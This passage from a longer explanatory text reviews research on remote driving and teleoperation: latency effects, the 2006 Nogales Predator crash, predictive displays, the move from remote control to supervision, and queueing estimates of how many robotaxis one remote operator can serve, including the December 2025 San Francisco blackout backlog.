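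In a fourth experiment, 18 people drove a real vehicle on a test track 36 km away, with delays of 155, 295 and 495 ms. Most noticed a change at 495 ms, and in preliminary results they rated the driving as more demanding. Some thought it was windy at the track. A driver who blames tiredness or the weather for a poor connection may not slow down or stop when the connection gets worse. Vay's screens show drivers the current delay, which seems a sensible precaution.

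*Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* (Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman, 2025) compared delays of 50 and 150 ms in a simulated city. The 29 participants, all students, showed no significant difference in completion times, braking, steering or workload. There were no crashes in the 50 ms condition and three in each of the two conditions at 150 ms. These numbers are too small to show whether the extra delay caused crashes.

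Longer delays have clearer effects. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people steering a mobile robot first became significantly slower and less accurate when the delay rose from 200 to 300 ms, though the published statistics imply only ten participants. Driving slowly does not always compensate for delay. In *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026), a test vehicle changed lanes on a banked road at 1.2 metres per second, about walking pace. With a delay of 500 ms and no steering assistance, the vehicle ended up 15 centimetres over the edge of its lane.

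Poor video can add to the difficulty. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues had 25 people drive a simulated car with two levels of added delay and two levels of video compression. Delay and compression each increased the strain on the drivers and modestly affected their driving. With 300 ms of added delay, the experimenters could show that drivers' speed was within 2 km/h of their speed under the best conditions when the video used 2,000 kilobits a second, but not when it used 500. An operator with a weak signal may therefore do better to accept a little more delay for a clearer picture.

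Their simulator already had a delay of 413 ms before they added any, so the total delay in their "100 ms" condition was over 500 ms. Some of the disagreement about limits may come from comparing added delays in one study with total delays in another. The limit also depends on the task. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 300 ms clearly impaired driving around traffic cones but was often tolerable in easier or slower manoeuvres. On this evidence, delay seems to start impairing driving at a total of between 200 and 500 ms, or less if the car is moving fast or has little room.

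### Steady and unsteady delay

The delay on a mobile network changes from moment to moment. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier work that found operators cope better with a small, steady delay than with a highly variable one. In one driving study, people even controlled the vehicle better with a constant delay of 358 ms than with a varying delay that averaged less than 100 ms.

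Beech, Stanton Fraser and Gilchrist (2026), in *Visuomotor adaptation and savings to constant and varying visual feedback delays*, found that people learned to steer with a varying delay about as quickly as with a constant one. Twenty people drove a simulated car with a constant steering delay of 230 ms. Another 20 had a delay that changed every 0.4 seconds to a random value between 130 and 330 ms. The software held the car at about 30 mph, so nobody could compensate by slowing down. Over four weekly sessions, both groups learned to keep closer to the middle of the road.

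Beech and colleagues suggest that people can learn the average of a varying delay if the average and spread stay constant, and that the delays in the earlier studies were less regular. This is plausible, but nobody has compared the two kinds of variation in the same task. Some of the earlier studies also included occasional very long delays, which might be harmful whatever the average. A real connection can freeze for a second or more, and we can infer little about how drivers would cope with that from a varying delay that never exceeds 330 ms.

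Because the participants had adapted to the delay, they steered less accurately when the experimenters removed it. On their first drive without it, they strayed an average of 21 centimetres further from the middle of the road than they had before the delay began. A remote driver who switches from a car with a slow connection to one with a fast connection might need a few minutes of easy driving to readjust.

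### The Nogales crash

The control station can cause an accident even when the link works. On 25 April 2006, a Predator B, an unmanned aircraft with a wingspan of 20 metres, was patrolling the Mexican border for US Customs and Border Protection. The pilot was flying it from a ground station at an Arizona army airfield. The station had two similar consoles, one for flying the aircraft and one for its camera, but either could do either job. According to the NTSB, the flying console froze, and the pilot switched control to the camera operator's console.

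Each console had the same lever, which controlled the engine's fuel supply on the flying console and the camera's iris on the camera console. When the camera console took over the flying, its lever was in a position that now shut off the fuel. The checklist required the pilot to match the levers before switching, but the pilot did not, and the engine stopped.

The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not realise why. The pilot deliberately cut the link because the aircraft's software would make it climb and follow a set route if it lost contact. Without engine power the aircraft could not climb, and it crashed near Nogales without hurting anyone.

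In a crewed aircraft, the pilot would almost certainly have heard the engine stop and felt the loss of thrust. The lack of these sensations therefore helped turn a wrong lever position into a crash. The lever problem was a case of mode confusion, like the knob on the Airbus that crashed near Strasbourg, so it can also occur in crewed aircraft. But a ground station makes it easy to give one lever unrelated functions, because only software connects the lever to the aircraft.

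The NTSB named the pilot's failure to follow the checklist and the absence of a required instructor as the probable cause. The pilot had only 27 hours of experience with this type of aircraft. The consoles had also frozen nine times in the previous three months, and nobody had found out why. A better-designed lever or a more reliable console would probably have prevented the accident, even with the same pilot and link.

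### What operators gain by being elsewhere

The Predator's pilot could not have died in the crash, and this protection is the most obvious advantage of remote operation. Majstorović and colleagues trace this protection in road vehicles to a 1997 experiment that used a joystick, a camera and ultrasound sensors. Even that simple system let the driver stay safe while the vehicle entered a dangerous place. People near the machine are not protected, and operators who are out of danger may also feel differently about the risk to others.

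A remote crew can also hand over to a fresh one every few hours and go home to sleep, while the crew of a ship or an aircraft has to stay aboard until the journey ends. If a remote operator falls ill, a colleague can take over while the machine keeps running. These handovers need careful procedures, because the new operator has to learn what is going on and the controls have to be in the right positions. The trouble at Nogales, for example, began with a transfer between two consoles in the same room.

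Having colleagues nearby also helps. A remote driver can ask a supervisor about an odd noise, or bring in an engineer who would never have been on board. However, Rea and Seo (2022) suggest in *Still Not Solved* that the large teams behind some robots may just make up for controls that are too hard for one person. Specialists in different fields can also struggle to communicate. Colleagues can only help if they are present, and the instructor at Nogales was absent.

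### Restoring touch and motion

The most direct remedy for a missing sensation is to reproduce it. The truck drivers whom Li and colleagues interviewed wanted to feel the vehicle move, and a motorised seat can imitate some of this movement. But in DLR's *Study on remote driving of vehicles* (2025), researchers from the German Aerospace Center and Delft University of Technology report that such feedback did not measurably improve performance or the driving experience in slow driving. This result may not hold at higher speeds, because hard braking from 50 km/h produces much more movement than gentle manoeuvres at low speed.

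Forces on the steering wheel seem more worthwhile. Both remote and on-board drivers have a significantly worse experience without them, although remote drivers need less force. But forces from a distant machine arrive late. A push that reaches the operator's hand half a second after the event can disturb the next movement and start the kind of swing that the crossover model describes. A station can avoid this by calculating the force locally from the operator's steering, but then the operator may not feel through the wheel that the real tyres are on ice.

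Vay mostly replaces touch with vision. Its screens show acceleration and braking forces and the car's planned path, and experienced drivers use the markings to judge where to stop. This is cheap and evidently useful, but it gives drivers even more to watch.

### More cameras, more sensors

Extra sensors can give a remote operator information that a driver on board lacks. Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki (2026) tested this in *Revisiting Direct Control* using lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Eighteen people, mostly students, drove a car-sized vehicle around a small obstacle course once with each of three displays. One showed images from three cameras, another showed only the lidar points, viewed from above and behind, and the third combined the front camera with an overhead lidar view.

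| Average result | Cameras only | Lidar only | Front camera and lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability rating (out of 100) | 64.7 | 51.1 | 77.9 |
| Workload rating (out of 100) | 42.7 | 48.0 | 34.6 |
| Time for one lap | 149 s | 168 s | 144 s |
| Collisions per lap | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Distance from the stop line | 45 cm | 28 cm | 27 cm |

The combined display was clearly better than lidar alone, but its only statistically significant advantage over the cameras was in usability. People hit obstacles about as often with it as with the cameras, although Kuczma and colleagues conclude that it "maximizes safety margins". They also discarded about 7% of the driving measurements as outliers, which may have removed some of the worst driving. The result does support giving drivers an overhead view that they like and find easy to use. Drivers averaged more than one collision a lap even though the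 video link added no more than 25 ms of delay, which shows how hard it is to judge space on a screen.

More information can also make things worse. Rea and Seo point out that people can attend to only so much at once, so each new sensor may add work without improving awareness. In an earlier study that Kuczma and colleagues set out to challenge, 150 people watched scenes without driving, and a bird's-eye view sometimes made important details harder to spot. Both studies may be right, because an overhead view helps people judge the distance to a cone but makes it hard to see which way a pedestrian is looking.

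An operator who can turn a robot's camera may forget which way it is pointing. At a robot rescue competition in 2002, an operator turned the camera to look at something and forgot to turn it back. Believing it faced forwards when it was pointing 90 degrees to the left, the operator drove the robot into the crowd. A person on board would rarely make this mistake, because they can always feel from their neck and body which way their head is facing.

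A headset restores this sense by letting the operator look around naturally, but it can cause nausea when the operator sees movement that the body does not feel. Kuczma and colleagues list eight earlier remote-driving studies with full-size vehicles, and only one both tested a headset and reported its number of participants, which was eight. Headsets may well help operators look around, but there is too little evidence from real vehicles to prefer them to ordinary screens for driving.

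### Predictive displays

A predictive display deals with delay by showing the operator where the machine probably is now. The simplest kind multiplies speed by delay and draws the car that far ahead of its position in the video. At 50 km/h with a delay of 150 ms, the offset is about 2.1 metres.

Musicant and colleagues tested a predictive display with a 150 ms delay and found no overall improvement in driving or workload. In one manoeuvre, a left turn through oncoming traffic, drivers' peak braking was more than twice as hard with the display as with a 50 ms delay and no display. The researchers think this may be because the prediction disappeared when the car stopped and reappeared as it moved off, which made the car seem further forward than intended.

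Predictive displays have done better with longer delays. In one simulator study that Musicant and colleagues review, a 500 ms delay reduced speed by 30% and increased deviation from the path by 148%. Adding a predictive display then raised speed by 29% and cut deviation by 35%. Multiplied together, these changes imply that drivers recovered to about 90% of their original speed but still strayed about 1.6 times as far from the path as they did without a delay.

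The type of task may matter as much as the length of the delay. Another study in the same review found that a predictive display helped people follow a path at 10 km/h with delays of only 70 to 150 ms. Musicant and colleagues had people make more decisions, such as whether to overtake or stop for a changing traffic light, and knowing the car's position to within two metres helps less with those decisions.

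A display that extrapolates from the car's own movement also cannot show a pedestrian who has just stepped into the road. Majstorović and colleagues describe a more advanced version that predicts the movements of other road users, but it too relies on what the cameras have already sent. They also describe a "free corridor" to bring the car to a safe stop if the connection fails. None of these displays lets a distant driver brake sooner for a hazard that has not yet appeared on the screen. To respond without waiting for the link, the car has to brake by itself, which means moving away from direct control.

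## Why remote control tends to become remote supervision

If the signal delay is long enough, people stop controlling a distant machine continuously, even when nobody tells them to. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, reported this from experiments at MIT with a manipulator that could only move in two directions and grip. When the signal was delayed, most operators made a movement, waited to see the result, then made the next one.

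They used this "move-and-wait" strategy so consistently that Ferrell could predict task times with a simple formula. Leaving out reaction time, it is roughly

*T* = *T*₀ + *Nd*,

where *T*₀ is the time the task takes without a delay, *N* is the number of waits and *d* is the delay. A task that takes 10 seconds without a delay and needs six waits would take about 28 seconds with a delay of three seconds.

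Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, repeated the test with an arm that copied the full range of the operator's arm and hand movements. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another, and lowered a plate with a hole in it over a peg. In half of the 360 trials, Black delayed their view of the arm by 3.5 seconds by recording the camera's picture on one video recorder and playing the tape back on a second. All three moved and waited, although Black had not suggested it and they did not know of the earlier experiments.

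The students crossed open space in a few large movements, but aligning an object took many small ones, each followed by a wait. The delay therefore lengthened the final positioning more than the rest of the task. Waiting was also difficult because the arm copied any movement of the operator's hand, and even breathing could make it drift.

Operators find it hard not to pause between movements when a machine responds late. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, people guided a robot arm along a path with delays of up to 2.5 seconds. They began pausing in the early trials, and the experimenters had to impose a pace to prevent it.

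Physical distance can break up continuous control by depriving operators of sensation as well as by adding delay. Draper, in *Human factors in telemanipulation*, describes an experiment with an arm that let operators feel the forces on it. When the experimenters switched this feedback off, operators who had moved smoothly began to move in steps and check the arm's position after each one.

### From waiting to supervising

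An operator who moves and waits already follows a supervisor's cycle of planning an action, committing to it, checking the result and planning the next. But Black's arm only copied the operator's hand, so it did nothing if a block slipped during a wait. In Sheridan's strict sense of supervisory control, the machine would have to detect the slip with its own sensors and respond. Once it can do that, the operator can give a single command to stack the block instead of making a dozen small movements.

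This suggests an argument that physical distance tends to produce functional distance:

1. Delay makes continuous control slow, unstable or both.
2. A machine that carries out a command using its own sensors does not need rapid feedback from the operator.
3. Designers can build a machine that carries out useful commands well enough.
4. Designers who face a delay will therefore give the inner control loop to the machine and leave the person to supervise.

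The evidence for the effects of delay is strong, and local feedback clearly avoids them. The argument is most likely to fail because the machine is not good enough at the task. Extending the relation for move-and-wait shows how good it has to be. Suppose the machine takes a time *M* to do the work and needs *k* commands, each of which costs one delay. If *k* is smaller than *N*, supervision is faster when

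*d* > (*M* − *T*₀) / (*N* − *k*).

For example, if a person needs 10 seconds plus six waits to do a task, and a machine needs 20 seconds plus two commands, each with one wait, supervision is faster only when the delay exceeds 2.5 seconds. If the machine works faster than the person, supervision is faster at any delay. If the machine cannot do the task, supervision does not help, however long the delay.

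A predictive display can also reduce the number of waits without automating the task. According to Sheridan, it lets the operator move a distant arm further before stopping, which saves several cycles of moving and waiting.

Moving and waiting works only if nothing important changes during the wait. A block on a table will still be in the same place after three seconds, but traffic will have moved. To wait for the picture, a remote driver has to stop the car, which may be dangerous. Road vehicles therefore begin to need some onboard control loops at much shorter delays than manipulators do.

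### Which loops the car closes

The six ways of commanding a distant car that Majstorović and colleagues review each leave different control loops to the car.

| Method | What the person sends | What the car controls by itself | What still depends on the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Steering and pedal inputs | Only the movement of its wheels and brakes | Keeping its lane and avoiding collisions |
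| Shared control | Steering and pedal inputs | Last-moment collision avoidance | Ordinary steering and speed |
| Trajectory guidance | A path and speeds | Keeping to the path | Avoiding collisions |
| Waypoint guidance | Points to pass through | Keeping to a path and avoiding collisions | Deciding where to go |
| Interactive path planning | A choice of path | Finding paths, following one and avoiding collisions | Deciding between the paths |
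| Perception modification | A correction to what the car has detected | All of the driving | Recognising the mistake |

Under shared control, the car can brake for a pedestrian without waiting for the operator, but the operator still has to steer despite the delay and may weave. Trajectory guidance lets the car hold its path steadily, but the operator has to notice the pedestrian. From waypoint guidance onwards, the car both holds its path and brakes for pedestrians itself.

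Some designs fall between these methods. Majstorović and colleagues describe one in which the operator uses a wheel and pedals as usual, but the system turns each input into a short path that ends in a standstill, so the car stops if no further input arrives. The operator can change course at any moment but has to keep steering, so the delay affects them more than it affects someone who draws a longer path and waits.

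### How experts rate the methods

*Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024) reports a workshop in which eight specialists from research and industry compared all six methods. They watched simulations of five situations in which a self-driving car was stuck, and rated each method on speed, the risk from a human mistake, robustness to a poor network, controllability and mental demand. They also ranked the methods for each situation. The table shows two of the five criteria and three of the five situations, where rank 1 is best.

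| Method | Poor network | Controllability | False obstacle | Unmapped roadworks | Left turn across traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | 6 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Shared control | 5 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Trajectory guidance | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Waypoint guidance | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Interactive path planning | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Perception modification | 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

The experts' rankings for a poor network follow the order of the methods exactly, as the argument from delay predicts. But nobody drove a car or measured anything. The experts reasoned that a bad connection disrupts occasional instructions less than a continuous stream, so their rankings are more a restatement of the argument than a test of it.

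The three methods of remote assistance (the last three in the table) generally did better than remote driving on every criterion except controllability. But the experts had assumed that an operator could disconnect as soon as he or she sent the instruction. If the operator had to watch the car complete the manoeuvre, remote assistance would lose much of its advantage in speed.

The experts' preferred method also depended on why the car was stuck. They ranked correcting the car's perception first when the car had stopped for an obstacle that did not exist. For a left turn through a gap in oncoming traffic, they clearly preferred remote driving, and half of them thought correcting the car's perception could not solve the problem. Shared control came first in a separate overall vote because it could help in so many situations.

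The workshop report recommends equipping a control station with shared control, interactive path planning and perception modification. That seems sensible, but a station designed mainly for advice would then still need a steering wheel and someone who can drive with it.

Measured comparisons are scarce. The report's review of earlier work found only one experiment that compared trajectory guidance with direct control. In that simulation, trajectory guidance coped better with delay and slippery roads but took longer. Another study found that perception modification was less mentally demanding than direct control. Every comparison in the review was with direct control, so the review has no measurements comparing the assistance methods with one another.

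### What operators want to tell a car

Remote assistance needs a set of commands that both the operator and the car can use. For *Devising a High-Level Command Language for the Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Tener and Lanir (2024) asked 17 people what commands they would give in ten difficult situations, including a fallen tree, missing lane markings and a sick passenger. Thirteen of the 17 had extensive experience of operating unmanned ground vehicles, and three had developed control systems for them. The participants watched simulations of nine situations and heard a description of the tenth, a flat tyre.

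The interviews were meant to produce commands that would let operators avoid steering. Even so, "take manual control" was the most common suggestion, with 72 mentions. "Continue" had 51, "reroute" 45, "pull over" 41 and "bypass" 39. Many of the other commands, such as contacting a passenger or calling the police, were unrelated to the car's movement.

These counts do not show how often a real car would need a remote driver, because Tener and Lanir chose the situations partly to provoke discussion. People who are used to steering vehicles remotely may also think of steering first. Still, the counts suggest that experienced operators would want to keep the option of steering.

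In a follow-up with seven of the participants, most thought that guiding a car by command was practical, but some commands were ambiguous. One participant asked whether a car told to "progress slowly" would keep creeping forward or move a fixed distance and stop. Another pointed out that if an operator told the car to keep a set gap behind a particular vehicle, that vehicle might drive away before the operator finished giving the command. Delay therefore affects commands too, and it includes the time an operator takes to choose one.

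Five of the seven preferred to drive manually when joining heavy traffic. One wanted the car to respond to each action immediately, in case a motorcycle entered the junction and the plan had to change. This agrees with the workshop's ranking for the left turn. Both results fit poorly with the argument from delay, because the two groups preferred remote driving in moving traffic, where a late response is most dangerous.

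There are two likely reasons for this preference. Neither group had to drive with a delay during the study, so the delay may have seemed a minor problem. The car's software had also already failed to find a way through in these situations, so the participants had good reason to doubt that it could carry out a vague instruction to go.

### Gaze and joystick on a simulated Moon

*Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares direct and supervisory control of the same simulated robot arm. Sixteen people wearing virtual-reality headsets used the arm to pick up rocks and put them on a platform. In one condition, they guided the arm throughout with a joystick. In the other, they looked at a rock, checked that the system had highlighted the right one, and pressed a button to make the arm pick it up. They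 then used the same method to choose where to put it.

The target was either the whole platform, 30 centimetres square, or a single 10-centimetre square on it. In some trials, participants also had to respond to spoken alerts, such as a warning of low oxygen. Everyone completed all 12 combinations of control method, target size and alerts, with three rocks in each.

| Average result | Joystick | Gaze and button |
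|---|---|---|
| Time per rock | 47.65 s | 18.43 s |
| Distance from the centre of the large target | 7.5 cm | 6.3 cm |
| Distance from the centre of the small target | 2.4 cm | 4.1 cm |
| Rocks placed in the large target | 144 of 144 | 144 of 144 |
| Rocks placed in the small target | 135 of 144 | 126 of 144 |
| Workload rating (out of 100) | 32.5 | 18.3 |

Supervision was much faster, and nearly three-quarters of the time saved came from grasping the rocks. Supervision also had a smaller error on the large target, but this matters less because participants could place a rock anywhere on the platform and had no reason to aim for the middle. On the small target, the joystick was clearly more accurate because participants could watch the rock approach and correct its position before letting go.

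The participants' eye movements show how their job changed. With the joystick, they looked at the arm's gripper 32% of the time and at the platform 20% of the time. Under supervision, they looked at the gripper 8% of the time and at the platform 39%, so they were mostly checking the goal instead of the movement. Alerts also slowed them less. On the large target, they added an average of 12% to 20% to the time with the joystick, but only 2% to 7% with gaze.

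The size of the time saving may not carry over to real work. The simulator gave the arm the exact position of every rock, whereas a real arm would have to locate the rocks with cameras. Thirteen of the participants had at most casual experience with joysticks, and trained astronauts would probably be faster. The clock also started at slightly different points in the two conditions, but this is unlikely to explain the 29-second gap.

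The poorer precision may be due more to aiming by gaze than to supervision. The eye tracker could be wrong by up to 1 degree, or about 1.7 centimetres at one metre, and the arm aimed exactly where the person seemed to be looking. If the operator could select the whole square, the arm could aim for its centre. This would not help with an irregular crack in a rock or a socket in an unexpected position, where the operator has to judge the final adjustment by eye.

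He and colleagues describe no added transmission delay, so their experiment shows that supervision can be worthwhile without one. A delay of several seconds would make joystick control even slower, and Black's results suggest that precise placement would suffer most. The automated arm also did worst at precise placement. When the delay is long, designers may therefore have the most reason to automate the part of the task that is hardest to automate.

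He and colleagues suggest letting the arm do the routine movements and the person take over for the last few centimetres. This fits their results, but the operator has to switch roles repeatedly. Draper warns that someone absorbed in controlling an arm may resist going back to monitoring it.

### When the software is the problem

Remote operators of self-driving cars usually step in because the software cannot handle a situation, so it is risky to rely on the same software to carry out their commands. In one analysis of California test cars from December 2020 to November 2021, object detection was the most common recorded cause of disengagement, with 708 of 2,629 cases. Shared control, waypoint guidance and interactive path planning all need the car to detect objects correctly.

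Under shared control, a car that detects an obstacle where there is none overrides the operator's command to steer forwards. The experts in the workshop ranked shared control last for this case. The operator needs a way to overrule the car's perception, but overruling it by mistake could remove the protection that made shared control attractive. Direct control avoids this conflict because it does not depend on the car's perception, but it brings back the full delay.

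The argument from delay is therefore strongest when the machine has a narrow problem and can handle everything else. A car that only needs permission to cross a solid line can do the rest of the manoeuvre itself, but a car that can no longer determine its position may need someone to steer it or go and fetch it.

### When the link fails

A remote driver's inputs stop arriving as soon as the link fails, so a directly controlled car needs a separate way to stop. A car following waypoints can finish the manoeuvre without further contact. This is a strong reason to use supervision on unreliable links, even if the usual delay is short.

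If the operator spots a mistake after the link fails, they cannot correct it. The experts rated remote assistance lower on controllability partly because an operator generally cannot change an instruction after sending it. One operator interviewed by Tener and Lanir had worked with an emergency stop button that used a separate network channel. Such a button helps if only the main link fails, but not if the car loses all contact. Designers therefore have to decide how far a car may travel on its last instruction. A limit of a few metres may leave it stuck in a junction, but letting it finish a whole route may take it into a hazard that only the operator would have recognised.

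### Distance without automation, and automation without distance

Remote control does not always turn into supervision. Draper reviews about 15 years of work at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which built and operated remote arms for places such as nuclear fuel plants. Radiation kept people out, but the work required dexterity and was hard to predict. Writing in the early 1990s, Draper expected continuous manual control to remain the operator's most important role for some time. If an arm responds almost at once, distance alone is little reason to automate it, and a person controlling it manually may still do the job better.

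Machines also take over inner loops when there is no delay. Speed, steadiness or relief from tedious work can be reason enough. An airliner's autopilot, for example, spares a pilot in the cockpit hours of small corrections. Hill and Bliss tested a computer-assisted arm at the Stanford Research Institute and found an advantage for supervisory control both with a three-second delay and without one.

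With robotaxis, functional distance came first and made physical distance possible, which is the reverse of the usual order. Developers gave the driving to software, which let them take the driver out of the car, and then added remote help for the cases that the software could not resolve. Delay still affects what kind of help a distant person can safely give. But even a perfect link would not end the pressure towards supervision, because one person can look after several cars if each needs help only occasionally.

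## One remote operator, many machines

Remote assistants for robotaxis are both functionally and physically distant from the cars, because software does the driving and they see the road only on a screen. One person can also serve many cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of roughly 3,000 robotaxis. The job combines the problems of supervision and distance, and adds the risk that two cars will need the same person at once.

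### From request to answer

In February and March 2026, seven companies answered questions about their remote staff from Edward Markey, a US senator. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, wrote that a truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers its request for help. Waymo's letter has the fullest account of how a company handles a request. Suppose that roadworks block a robotaxi's lane:

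1. The car's software finds the scene ambiguous and sends a request. It may do this even if it could safely continue without help.
2. A central system assigns the request to a free agent with the right certification for that kind of task.
3. The agent looks at the scene, then answers a question or suggests a path.
4. The car compares the advice with what its sensors detect at that moment, and follows, delays or rejects it.
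5. The agent returns to the pool and takes the next request, which may come from another car in another city.

Agents answer requests in "a matter of seconds" on average. The software stays in control throughout and resolves most requests itself before the agent replies. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it.

The agent's thinking takes up most of the response time. Waymo's median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines, so if an answer takes five seconds, the round trip over the link accounts for no more than about half a second.

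### Rebuilding the situation

A driver approaching the roadworks might see a worker wave the car in front through, then turn away to talk to a colleague. An agent who connects ten seconds later sees cones, the worker's back and a stationary car, but has not seen the wave. Agents who answer calls avoid the decline in vigilance that comes with long monitoring, but they start every call with no situation awareness. Predicting what will happen next is probably the hardest part, because it depends on how things were moving before the agent connected.

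Some companies send the agent more than a picture. Motional's cars send a proposed plan with the request, and Zoox's staff can see what the software has detected and what it plans to do. This should save time, but it also directs the agent's attention to the software's interpretation of the scene, which may be wrong. A replay of the last few seconds would show some of what led to the request, although watching it would lengthen every call. Waymo measures its agents on handling time as well as correctness, so they have some reason not to look for long.

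### The fan-out estimate

The usual estimate of how many machines one person can manage comes from research on ground robots. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, give it as

machines per operator ≈ neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Neglect time is how long a machine can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring its performance back up. If each car can drive for nine minutes without help and then needs one minute of help, one operator can handle ten cars, because the operator can help the other nine while the first drives alone.

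This is an upper limit because it assumes that the operator never rests and that each car needs help just as the operator finishes with another. Mitchell and colleagues cite research that found operators should spend no more than 70% of their time interacting with machines. In the example, that would reduce the number of cars from ten to seven.

They also add waiting to the formula. A machine may wait in a queue while the operator deals with another, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. (It also waits while the operator works on its problem, but the interaction time already includes that.) The estimate becomes

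machines per operator ≈ neglect time / (interaction time + queueing time + time to notice) + 1.

Modest delays make a large difference. The table keeps the neglect time at nine minutes and adds 30 seconds at each step.

| What the estimate includes | Time per request | Machines per operator |
|---|---|---|
| One minute of help | 1 min | 10 |
| Also switching to the car and understanding its situation | 1.5 min | 7 |
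| Also waiting in a queue | 2 min | 5.5 |
| Also waiting for the operator to notice | 2.5 min | 4.6 |

A car that sends a request removes most of the last delay, but only for problems that its software recognises.

### What happened with four drones

Mitchell and colleagues tested these ideas with people who each supervised four simulated drones. The drones flew themselves and had to destroy a set of targets within a limited time. The computer gave one of four levels of help with the schedule.

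At the highest level of automation, the computer acted unless the operator objected. This gave the best results on several measures, but drones also destroyed more friendly targets by mistake. Results were worst at the level where the computer predicted when the operator would be overloaded and suggested ways to avoid it. Operators tried to perfect the schedules of all four drones instead of dealing with the next few minutes, and the extra work overwhelmed them.

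Most of the waiting occurred because operators had not noticed that a drone needed them. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the number of vehicles one person can supervise has a clear upper limit, because the person has to keep up with events. This seems right for drones on a shared mission but applies less to robotaxis, whose operators don't have to follow each trip.

Earlier experiments show how much the limit depends on the machine. Navy personnel managed up to 12 simulated Tomahawk missiles, which need no help to stay stable and never have to land. In two other studies, people coped with two or four drones if they had basic decision support, but did much worse with more manual control. A real Predator at that time needed three operators. An unusual problem could still overload them, as when a Predator iced up over Bosnia in 1999 and crashed.

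### Sharing the calls

The fan-out formula treats the time in the queue as a fixed number, but the queue grows as machines are added. Goodall (2020), in *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, deals with this by using the Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan their staffing. Let *λ* be the number of requests per hour and *μ* the number that one operator can complete per hour. Then *a* = *λ*/*μ* is the average number of operators who are busy. If there are *m* operators and *P* is the probability that a request has to wait, the average wait over all requests is

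*W* = *P* / (*μ*(*m* − *a*)).

As *a* approaches *m*, the denominator approaches zero and the wait becomes very long. For example, suppose each car makes three requests an hour at random times, and each request takes one minute on average.

| Arrangement | Requests that wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| One operator with 10 cars | 50% | 60 s |
| Ten operators sharing 100 cars | 4% | 0.4 s |
| Ten operators sharing 100 cars, with 80% more requests | 67% | 40 s |

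Every row has the same ratio of cars to operators. Sharing helps a great deal because ten operators are rarely all busy at once by chance, but a general rise in requests removes nearly all the benefit.

Goodall used the model to estimate how many operators the United States would need if every vehicle drove itself. About 19,000 operators working in shifts would be enough if each vehicle needed five minutes of help once every 397 hours, but about 7.2 million would be needed if each vehicle needed that help once an hour. Goodall based the 397 hours on how often Waymo's test cars disengaged in 2018, because nobody outside the companies knew how often cars would request help.

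That rate is probably far too low for today's requests. On the same assumptions, about six operators on duty could look after 3,000 cars, whereas Waymo had about 70. Some of the difference arises because Waymo's agents also check whether cars are clean and deal with collisions. But the difference still suggests that cars request advice much more often than test drivers used to take over.

Goodall also modelled a sudden evacuation that put an extra million cars on the road at the busiest hour of the night shift. This raised the load by less than 6%, yet 57% of requests had to wait. Goodall gives the average wait for queued cars as eight seconds, but the formula averages over all requests, so those that queued would have waited about 14 seconds. Either wait would be tolerable for a car that had stopped somewhere safe. But the scenario assumed that each car would request help no more often than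 usual, and in a real emergency many cars may meet the same problem at once.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights along major routes in San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote agent for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited too long for an answer and added to the congestion.

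The timing of the requests probably mattered more than their total number. Even if all 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second check, 70 agents could have finished in less than an hour. This estimate is rough because the count leaves out cars that got stuck, and Waymo may have had a different number of agents on duty that day.

Late answers can also create more work. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society published a comment on pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. To clear such a jam, staff may have to move the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if each agent treats one car as a separate case. Queueing models like Goodall's leave out this problem because they assume that requests are independent.

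The delays also affected people outside the cars. At a later city hearing, summarised by the county transportation authority (SFCTA), officials heard that at least three Waymo cars had directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. Waymo said the surge had also slowed its answers on the hotline for emergency crews.

Philip Koopman, whose classification of operator roles appeared earlier, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The distinction is useful, but better operations or better software could have prevented the backlog. According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo responded with a software update that gives cars more information about regional power cuts, which should reduce the number of requests. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff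 are and makes fewer robotaxis available if they are stretched. This limit is sensible, but it works better for new trips than for cars already in traffic.

### Several ships under one officer

A ship on the open sea can go much longer than a car without help. If it needs five minutes of attention every two hours, the fan-out formula gives about 25 ships per operator. That is almost certainly too many to be safe, because the formula does not account for how quickly the operator must respond.

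Rødseth and Wennersberg's rule for autonomous ships was that the automation must predict trouble further ahead than the time the operator needs to take over. With several ships per operator, that time has to include the wait:

*T*_DL > *W* + *T*_MR.

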